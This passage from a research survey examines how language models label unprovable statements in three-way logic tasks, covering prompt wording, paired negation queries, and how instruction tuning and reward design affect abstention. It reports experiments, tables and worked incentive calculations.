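2. The language model proposes that iron can conduct electricity. The proof still fails, because nothing connects the properties of iron to those of the nail.
3. The language model adds that objects made of a conductive material conduct electricity. The proof now succeeds.
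4. The language model checks whether the added statements are true in the real world. They pass, so the answer is True.

This is similar to GPT-5 adding its own premises to its proofs, which Kim and colleagues counted as a fault. But OpenIKLR is meant to answer a question about the world, so an added premise is acceptable if it is true.

OpenIKLR can also answer False, in a way that resembles the closed-world rule. It makes up to four attempts to complete the proof. If the proof succeeds in at least three attempts but the added statements fail the fact check every time, the answer is False. For "Anne is tall", the language model might add the premise that kind people are tall. This would complete the proof, but the fact check should reject the premise. After three such attempts, the system could answer False merely because it had found no true fact to support the statement. If none of these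 conditions applies, OpenIKLR uses the language model's own step-by-step answer.

Mo and colleagues tested the system on problems from FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval. They had GPT-4.1 identify premises that were common knowledge, and removed up to four from a problem. These are the accuracies on the versions in which 90% of the problems had lost premises:

| Method | FOLIO, DeepSeek-V3.2 | FOLIO, GPT-5 | Multi-LogiEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 |
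|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 23.75% | 20.84% | 20.74% | 15.02% |
| Chain of thought | 83.36% | 80.26% | 50.64% | 52.79% |
| OpenIKLR | 90.81% | 84.49% | 68.53% | 66.95% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the one the full set of premises would give, even when premises have been removed. This is part of the reason LINC scores low here. If a removed premise was essential, LINC's theorem prover should return Unknown, which is correct for a three-way task but counts as an error in this test. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, removed evidence from FEVER claims and trained a model to answer Not Enough Info.

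The high chain-of-thought scores on FOLIO suggest that models often fill such gaps without a special system. Filling them helps here but causes errors in a strict three-way task.

Common sense is also a looser standard than entailment. Mo and colleagues' fact-check prompt allows a statement to pass if it describes a general tendency, even one with exceptions. A proof that relies on such a statement shows what is usually true, but the case in question may be an exception.

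## Experiments with the wording of prompts and labels

In ClosureBench, the correct answers depend on the rule for missing facts. Other researchers have kept the correct answers the same and changed which labels they offer, what they call those labels, what they warn the model against and how often they ask the question.

### Adding Unknown to the list of answers

In *WAKENLLM*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied cases where models answer Unknown because they fail to solve a problem. In 2026 they rewrote the paper as *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, which tests whether models answer Unknown partly because the prompt lists it as an option.

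One experiment used 500 True or False items from FOLIO and another 500 from FLD, a dataset of computer-generated logic puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite first chose between True and False. They then answered the same items with a third option, Unknown (Uncertain on FOLIO). Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

When Unknown was offered as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the items whose gold label was True or False, and their accuracy on those items fell by 19.8 points. The rate of these wrong Unknown answers ranged from 39% to 69% on FLD and from 15% to 22% on FOLIO. The models also answered Unknown on 85.1% of the items where it was the gold label, so they weren't choosing it at random. On a test with equal numbers of each label, the option would still raise overall accuracy, adding about 28 points from the Unknown items and subtracting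 about 13 from the others.

Changing the label's appearance made little difference to how often the models answered Unknown on settled items:

| Change to the three-option prompt | Largest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Letters A, B and C for the three labels | 6.3 points | 1.7 points |
| "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" | 6.2 points | 2.5 points |

Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no statistically significant effect in any of 12 comparisons. Moving the option to first or second place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

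Ling and colleagues found that a model would judge a logical conclusion to be "Cerulean", a shade of blue, when that word was the extra option. They conclude that the extra option triggers the behavior whatever it means. But their instruction still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could work out what "Cerulean" stood for. The result shows that the label's name hardly matters when the instruction makes its meaning clear. The main comparison has a similar flaw. Its two-option instruction mentioned only true and false, so Ling and colleagues changed the instruction and the list of labels together.

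They also used copies of the models hosted by a partner company, and warn that these perform very differently from the public versions. The percentages may not apply to the models most people use.

### Did the models know the answers?

To find out whether the models could have solved the items, Ling and colleagues returned to the wrong Unknown answers, removed that option and asked again. The models were now right 66.1% of the time. If a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest with even odds, then:

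0.661 = α + (1 − α) / 2, so α ≈ 0.32

On this estimate, the models had already found the answer in about a third of these cases. However, the follow-up also included a statement that the problem could be solved and an instruction to pay more attention, so some models may have found a proof only on the second attempt.

The guesses may not have had even odds either. A model that answers False whenever it finds no proof will get every item whose correct label is False right. On QMFOL, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off answered Unknown nearly four times as often on False items as on True ones. If it had to replace those Unknown answers and always chose False, it would be right on 79% of those items without proving anything.

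One of Ling and colleagues' examples illustrates the problem. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that Jack is either a human or a phone. If "either … or" excludes both, Jack is not a phone, so the statement "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is False. GPT-5.4-nano missed this step and answered Uncertain, on the grounds that Jack could be a human and not an iPhone. Ling and colleagues comment that this possibility refutes the statement, so the reasoning supports False and only the final label is wrong. But one situation in which a statement is false shows only that the premises don't prove it, so Uncertain was the right conclusion from the model's incomplete reasoning. When the model had only two options, it answered False, which was correct but may have reflected only a lack of support for the statement.

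The overall drop in accuracy also suggests that the models knew less than the estimate implies. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and it would have fallen by about 17 (half of 34.5) if the models had been guessing on all the items they later called Unknown. Most of the lost accuracy could therefore have come from lucky guesses, provided that the models' other answers changed little on balance.

### When a label's name conflicts with its definition

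In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of entailment, neutral and contradiction but kept the names, a harder test than replacing a name with a synonym, which keeps the label's meaning. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, and scored the models with a correlation that is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and an average of 0.74 with the swapped ones. The scores appear to count the usual meaning of each name as correct. If so, a model that followed the new definitions would have averaged below zero, so GPT-4 seems to have relied mainly on the usual meanings of the names.

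Newer models built to choose among defined options can do the same. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes a test of one such model, Laya, on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options. Moving each name to the neighboring option's definition changed 79.7% of Laya's choices and lowered its accuracy, judged by the definitions, to 15.5%.

A label's wording can affect weaker models even when it doesn't conflict with the label's definition. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports results for GPT-3.5 on five-option math problems where the final option was correct. The model chose that option 17% of the time when it was worded "Something else" and 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above". With eleven options, the difference almost disappeared.

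For a three-way task, a prompt that redefines "false" as "not established" is risky because a model may keep using the word in its ordinary sense. Its errors would then be weak evidence of how it reasons under the new definition.

### A warning drawn from the model's mistakes

A prompt can also warn about a specific mistake, as the LLMpedia checker's prompt does. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, had a language model decide which warnings to write. On FOLIO, the procedure was:

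1. GPT-4.1-mini answered 100 training items five times each. Its system prompt told it only to think step by step and solve the task.
2. GPT-4.1 read the failed attempts and sorted the errors into categories.
3. The procedure dropped categories that came from a single problem and kept up to ten of the most frequent.
4. GPT-4.1 wrote advice for each category, with a wrong and a right example, and added it to the prompt.

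The first item in the new prompt was an instruction not to label a conclusion False instead of Uncertain just because the premises don't prove it. In its example, "Some cats are black" leaves open whether all cats are black. GPT-4.1 had instructions to put frequent errors first, so this was probably the largest category of error.

The second item was a warning against the reverse mistake, answering Uncertain when the statement is False. For example, if all dogs bark, then "Some dogs do not bark" is False. The third item concerned the first error again and was an instruction to the model not to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of falsity.

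Singh and colleagues tested the prompt on 203 other FOLIO items, with 16 runs per item. They also tested prompts from two existing automatic methods, MIPROv2 and GEPA:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| MIPROv2 | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| GEPA | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| With advice on frequent errors | 81.3% | 82.5% |

The gains of 6.3 and 6.9 points cannot be attributed to the first warning, because Singh and colleagues never removed it alone. The nearest evidence is a comparison of advice with different numbers of categories. On the 100 items used to write the advice, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 72.5% with the original prompt, 78.4% with advice on three categories and 79.5% with advice on ten. Three categories were enough for most of the gain, but each run built its own list, so they may not have been the three described above.

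Even then, the second warning could have contributed as much as the first, and so could the new prompt's opening instruction to distinguish what the premises entail, contradict or leave uncertain. The original system prompt didn't explain the labels. On DeepSeek, GEPA reached the same accuracy without sorting errors into categories, although its prompt may have contained similar advice.

Singh and colleagues also counted failures before and after the change, in six categories on FOLIO and six on a set of math competition problems. Failures fell in 11 of the 12 categories. This is consistent with the warnings having worked, but advice about one error could also have reduced another.

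### Asking about a statement and its negation

A model given a warning still produces a single answer, whereas Huang and colleagues' method compares the model's answers about H and ¬H, which the negation map links. The idea is older than their method. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stored a model's answers and used a solver to flip those that clashed with others. The survey also gives the example of Llama-2 70B answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

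Huang and colleagues need no solver and no store of earlier answers. For each item, their program does the following:

1. Ask the model for a three-way label for H and, in a separate prompt, for ¬H.
2. If one answer is True and the other False, return the answer for H.
3. Otherwise, ask again about each side that the model called Unknown. If it still answers Unknown, it must name the missing premise.
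4. If the answers are now True and False, return the one for H. If only one side has a True or False answer, use that answer and reverse it if it was about ¬H.
5. If both sides are still Unknown, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail ¬H? A yes only for H gives True, and a yes only for ¬H gives False. Any other pair gives Unknown.
6. If the answers are both True or both False, ask the model to settle the conflict.

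On the 204 FOLIO items, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2, a gain of 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.4), and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of 6.8 points (3.4 to 10.3). The method averaged between four and five calls per item.

Claude started so low because, without written reasoning, it answered Unknown on 75.5% of all items, although only 34% had that gold label.

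The fourth step favors True and False over Unknown, since one definite answer overrides an Unknown on the other side. Suppose a model wrongly gives a definite answer to a share e of questions about gold-Unknown items. If its two answers are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

1 − (1 − e)²

Claude made this mistake on 19% of the gold-Unknown items when asked once, so the formula gives 34%. With the full method, its error rate was 30%, and its false answers on these items rose from 4 to 8. For GPT-5.2, the formula gives 22%, but the error rate stayed at 12%, and false answers fell from 5 to 4. The later questions, or a link between GPT-5.2's two answers, must have prevented the increase.

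Paired questions also can't correct a model that strictly follows the closed-world rule, because its two answers fit the negation map and the program would accept them at the second step. A model that rejects every unsupported statement would reach the sixth step. Huang and colleagues write that the model must then choose between True and False, though Unknown may be correct, but their published prompt also allows Unknown.

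Some of the gain may come simply from asking again. In one example, the gold label for "The Picuris Mountains are in Texas" is Unknown. GPT-5.2 answered False in the single-question test but Unknown in the first step of the paired method, although both used the same prompt and a setting that reduces randomness. The change therefore didn't come from asking about the negation. GPT-5.2's gain was a net nine items, so a few such changes would matter. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether asking the original question four or five times would work as well. But more calls alone are not enough, since an early three-call version without the yes-or-no questions left GPT-5.2's accuracy on 500 training items unchanged at 63.2%.

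### An open-world reminder that backfired

A reminder about missing facts can make a model's answers worse when the relevant fact is given. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, gave GPT-5.4 questions in OWL, a formal language for describing categories and their members. In one question, a VIP customer is someone who has spent more than 1,000, each customer has exactly one spending figure, and this customer's figure is 500. The customer is therefore not a VIP, but GPT-5.4 answered "unknown".

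On 180 questions built from one template, GPT-5.4 was right 43.9% of the time, and 99 of its 101 errors were "unknown" where the answer was "no". Qi and colleagues then allowed up to three follow-ups after a wrong answer:

| Follow-up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong, reconsider" | 81.7% |
| The correct answer from a logic program | 97.8% |
| The correct answer, plus a reminder that missing facts are not denials | 67.2% |

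The 97.8% is weak evidence about reasoning because the follow-up gave the model the answer. But giving the same answer helped much less when the reminder was attached. In 56 of the 59 remaining errors, the model still answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "no". In some responses, GPT-5.4 correctly argued that the customer could not be a VIP but still answered "unknown". Three other models rarely or never made this mistake on a smaller set of questions, so the reminder might not affect them the same way.

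### Reducing one error without increasing the other

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measured the trade-off on SNLI by changing only what the instruction emphasized. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the share of each gold label that it got right:

| Emphasis in the instruction | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Overall accuracy |
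|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 85.8% |
| Support for the hypothesis | 88.0% | 69.3% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Conflict with the premise | 77.8% | 97.0% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Missing information | 75.4% | 53.6% | 97.0% | 75.4% |

Emphasizing missing information raised recall on neutral pairs by 7.8 points but lowered recall on contradictions by 27.1. The published totals imply that the share of non-neutral pairs that the model labeled neutral rose by about 20 percentage points. The model became more likely to answer neutral on every kind of pair, but no better at telling them apart.

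*MuSeToM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in stories about whether a character changes a belief. Adding an option for insufficient information cut wrong "changed" answers from 41.7% to 35.0%, but it cut correct ones more, from 76.7% to 59.2%.

Changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error without adding much of another. When Kim, Choi and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the instruction that emphasized conflict, its recall on contradictions rose from 18.7% to 45.2%, while recall on neutral pairs stayed at about 77% and recall on entailments fell by only a percentage point. With paired questions, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered Unknown less often and made no more errors on items whose correct label was Unknown. Singh and colleagues' prompt improved accuracy, so it did more than exchange one error for another, but without separate figures for each label we can't tell whether both became rarer.

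An unknown-to-false rate describes a model under a particular instruction. Changing one emphasis in the instruction moved Qwen3-4B's rate of over-answering Unknown by about 20 points, much more than synonyms or letters did in Ling and colleagues' experiment. The model also matters, since rates on FLD differed by 31 points between models under the same prompt. A lower unknown-to-false rate under a new instruction is an improvement only if the model doesn't lose as many correct False answers in return.

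## The same models before and after further training

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt affects only the answers the model gives while the prompt is in use. Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and then train it on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. To make a reasoning model, they also train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model may learn this by imitating another model's reasoning or through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct final answers.

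Any of these training stages could change how often a model answers "false" when the evidence leaves a statement unknown. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 can't show which stage is responsible, because the two models differ in too many ways. Comparing versions of one underlying model is more useful, but few such comparisons use an explicit Unknown label.

### Supervised training on labeled examples

Few researchers have compared a base model with its own instruction-tuned version, label by label, on Neutral or Unknown items. More have trained models on labeled three-way examples, but many didn't test the model beforehand. Qiu and colleagues did test before fine-tuning in their fact-checking experiment, and they found that how much recall fell on hard Unknown items afterward depended heavily on the evidence in the training data.

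In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026), Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues trained two sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on 800 FOLIO items and tested them on 203 others, 69 of which were Unknown. They gave some versions the stories in English, some in CLIF, a logical notation that uses words such as "forall" and "implies", and some in both.

The larger model recognized Unknown items about equally well from English alone and from English with CLIF. But it was more likely to call an Unknown item False when its input included CLIF, although the stories and labels were the same. Abi Akl and colleagues suggest that CLIF's compact notation encourages reasoning by refutation. Another possible explanation, at least for the version that saw both, is that it leaned towards False in general, since it also usually answered False when it got True items wrong. The researchers didn't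 test Flan-T5 before training it on FOLIO, so the results show the effect of the notation but not of the training.

Training on textual entailment data may encourage unknown-to-false errors on other kinds of text. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a test of 1,008 pairs, of which 905 are neutral and 66 are contradictions. Models fine-tuned on entailment datasets labeled many neutral pairs as contradictions and many others as entailments. Google's Gemini Ultra made far fewer of both errors, but it is a different model, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. Real contradictions are so rare in this test that a model that mislabeled 7% of the neutral pairs as contradictions would produce almost as many false contradictions as there are real ones.

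### Rewarding the correct label, including Unknown

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare three models before and after training on a task with an Unknown label. (They are not the group that built JustLogic.) They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Responses earned points for the correct label (True, False or Unknown) and for following the required format. The models received each problem in both a formal language and English.

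| Model | ProofWriter, before → after | FOLIO, before → after | e-SNLI, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3% → 88.0% | 88.0% → 90.5% | 93.0% → 96.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.7% → 74.3% | 73.5% → 77.5% | 82.3% → 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% → 49.3% | 57.0% → 61.0% | 74.0% → 80.3% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the main results don't report it for each label. Qwen3-8B got 256 of the 300 ProofWriter items right before training and 264 after. The model could have made this gain by finding more proofs while recognizing fewer Unknown items.

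The reward's contribution is also unclear. Averaged over six datasets, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.7% with the real reward, and to 91.9% when each response received a random score. Random scores contain no information about the correct label, so most of the gain may have had another cause. The difference between the two rewards, 0.76 points, is about 13 of the 1,700 test items.

Rewards that were consistently wrong had a much larger effect. In another version, the model wrote separate arguments for True, False and Unknown, and each argument received its own reward. Average accuracy was 93.7% with correctly assigned rewards, but 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the True and False arguments.

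### When "no" means "does not follow"

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on 200 short arguments. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The prompt asked whether statement B follows from statement A, so "no" means that B doesn't follow, not that B is false.

One of the arguments is "It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold." In a three-way task, the conclusion would be labeled Unknown, because it may or may not be cold. But the conclusion doesn't follow, so "no" is the correct answer to the question in the prompt. All four reasoning models correctly answered "no" to every argument of this form, but reading "no" as False would give them an unknown-to-false rate of 100% on these arguments.

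Most of the models rarely answered "undetermined". The exception was Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which gave this answer on up to 95% of the items for some types of argument. Its reasoning counterpart, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, didn't. The table shows how often four of the models chose neither "yes" nor "no" on 120 arguments where textbook logic and everyday usage disagree, such as "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake."

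| Model | Basic prompt | Asked to reason step by step | Told to use strict formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 44.2% | 20.0% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 2.8% | – | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 2.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.3% | – | 0.3% |

The instruction to use formal logic almost eliminated the difference between the Olmo models. Olmo Instruct may therefore have been answering whether A settles B, which is not the question Ozeki and colleagues intended. Qwen Instruct seems to have done this on one item. The premise was that an athlete is allowed to wear compression gear, and the conclusion was that the athlete is allowed not to wear it. The model reasoned that the premise gives no information about not wearing it and answered "undetermined", which would be correct in a three-way task.

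The two Olmo models come from the same base model, but Ozeki and colleagues didn't test it, so their results don't show whether reasoning training made Think less likely to answer "undetermined" or other training made Instruct more likely to. They write that the two Qwen models also share a base, but this is less certain. Their tables and sample responses give both models 30 billion parameters, while their text gives the thinking model 80 billion, which would make a shared base unlikely but is probably a mistake.

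### Abstention after reasoning training

There is more evidence about abstention, which includes saying "I don't know", asking for missing details or pointing out that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a model asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram should point out that it doesn't know the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises or ask for opinions, so abstaining covers much more than answering Unknown.

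Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even though s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on answerable reasoning questions. They often invented the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

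Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, allows a more detailed comparison because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during instruction tuning and the next stage, which trained the model on people's preferences between responses. But on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, the kind closest to Unknown items, abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning on math and on instructions whose results a program can check, reduced abstention further.

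*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen, Olmo and Phi. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned models did better on the unanswerable ones overall. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of a correct response on answerable questions, relative to unanswerable ones, were about five times as high for the reasoning models as for the instruction-tuned models. But this difference would also grow if reasoning training only improved the answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't measure lost abstention alone.

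On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning anyway.

### Where the lost Unknowns go

A model that abstains less doesn't necessarily answer False more often. On a math problem with a missing number, a model that fails to abstain gives a numerical answer, which is neither True nor False. In a three-way task, a model that stops answering Unknown must answer True or False instead, but the fall in recall on Unknown doesn't show how often it gives each answer. If recall falls from 80% to 56%, the two error rates together rise from 20% to 44%, and the unknown-to-false rate after the fall could be anywhere from 0 to 44%.

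A model that invents missing facts will often answer True. In the ClosureBench scenario about Service F, a model that assumed the service had deployment approval would conclude that it may deploy, while a model that treated the missing approval as a denial would answer False. Both answers would count as failures to abstain. When Qiu and colleagues' DeBERTa stopped recognizing hard Unknown items, most of its wrong answers were Supported.

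Reasoning training does not always make a model avoid the third label either. On JustLogic, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 correctly labeled about 95% of the Uncertain items, although many of those items were easy.

### Rewards that never credit Unknown

Several research groups suggest that reasoning training reduces abstention because its rewards favor guessing. If every training problem has an answer and only that answer earns a reward, a model can earn a reward by guessing but not by abstaining.

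Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared two ways of training models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In ordinary training, a correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other response received 0. In the modified training, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, mostly by deleting a condition or making it vague, and gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those problems.

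The effect on the incentives is simple to work out. Suppose a model judges that a problem has a probability q of being unanswerable, and that it could solve an answerable version with probability p. The average rewards are:

| | Giving an answer | Saying "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | p (if every problem is answerable) | 0 |
| Modified training | (1 − q) × p | q |

In ordinary training, answering is always at least as good as saying "I don't know". In the modified training, "I don't know" is better when q > p / (1 + p), where p is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem and q is its estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable. If p is one half, for example, the model should abstain when q is greater than one third.

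After ordinary training, the share of unanswerable word problems on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" fell from 30% to 8%. The table compares the two kinds of training on those problems:

| Model | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

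The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%, before it learned to abstain. The modified training lowered accuracy for the other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a harder math competition. Some of the "unanswerable" training problems could in fact be solved, and about 13% of the problems in a sample failed a check by Shi and colleagues.

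The change also carried over to questions outside math. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But their tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model might have answered "I don't know" to those too.

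*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports increasing abstention by rewarding it. On questions with missing information, this training raised the abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The trained Qwen model detected the missing information on 77.8% of the questions, so it still answered some questions after detecting that information was missing.

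Gu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. When these models identified missing information, they almost always abstained. The new reward also deducted a point for abstaining on an answerable question, but nothing for a wrong answer. If a model had an even chance of solving a question when it was answerable, abstaining would now give a higher expected score on that part of the reward only if the probability that the question was unanswerable exceeded 60%. This should discourage models from answering Unknown too often, but it could also encourage guessing.

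Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded shorter reasoning as well as correct answers and correct abstentions. For a chain of n sentences that first mentions missing information in sentence k, their reward was:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

A model that noticed the problem in sentence 5 and abstained after 20 sentences would score 0.63. If it stopped after sentence 6, it would score 0.92. A model could also raise its score by noticing the problem later, but in practice the main change was that the chains became 44% shorter on average.

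Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a reward for correctness alone and one with a simple penalty for length. Both gave credit for abstaining, and all three rewards made the models abstain more often. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points with the new reward, 2 with correctness alone and 9 with the length penalty. Rewarding shorter reasoning therefore wasn't necessary to increase abstention, though it reduced computation.

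These experiments show that crediting abstention can restore it, but not that missing credit caused every earlier loss. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, counted how often models declined to answer factual questions from two benchmarks:

| Size | Instruction-tuned | Trained to imitate reasoning | Then trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
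| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The large difference appears before any further training with rewards, between the instruction-tuned models and those trained by imitation. The latter were trained to imitate the outputs of a DeepSeek-R1 model, which may have passed on a habit from its own training with rewards. Their training data may also have contained few examples of declining to answer. Tülu's drop on questions with missing context came during supervised training too, so rewards can't be the whole explanation.

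### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of one model on the same three-way items after each stage of training. Such a test would settle how training affects the error of answering "false" when the correct answer is "unknown". The released versions of Tülu 3 and their base model would be a good place to start.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could take one of these versions and train several copies for the same number of steps:

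- One copy would see only True and False problems.
- Another would also see Unknown problems and earn credit for labeling them correctly.
- A third would see the same problems as the second but receive random rewards, since these accounted for much of the gain in the VeriLogic experiment.

The test should have equal numbers of True, False and Unknown items. The Unknown statements should be about the same people and invented properties as the premises, and half should contain "not". Every version of the model should get the same prompt with a few worked examples, because a base model may not follow instructions without them.

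The results should include the full table of correct labels against answers, along with any unusable responses, because accuracy alone can hide large differences. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) tested four small models on 204 FOLIO items. They asked separately whether the premises implied each statement and whether they implied its negation, then turned the model's probabilities into a three-way answer. Qwen2.5-3B answered True or False on 7.4% of the items and TinyLlama-1.1B on 79.4%, yet accuracy differed by less than 10 points across the four models.

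The test would also need to be fairly large. With 300 Unknown items, an unknown-to-false rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a small change between stages could be due to chance. Repeating the training from different random starts would show how much the results vary between runs.

If a copy trained without Unknown problems had lower recall on Unknown after training, its answers to plain and negated statements could help explain why, as with the two questions about Anne. The model might have adopted a closed-world rule, or it might have started answering False to anything the premises didn't support. If it answered True to both kinds of statement, it might be adding the missing premises itself.
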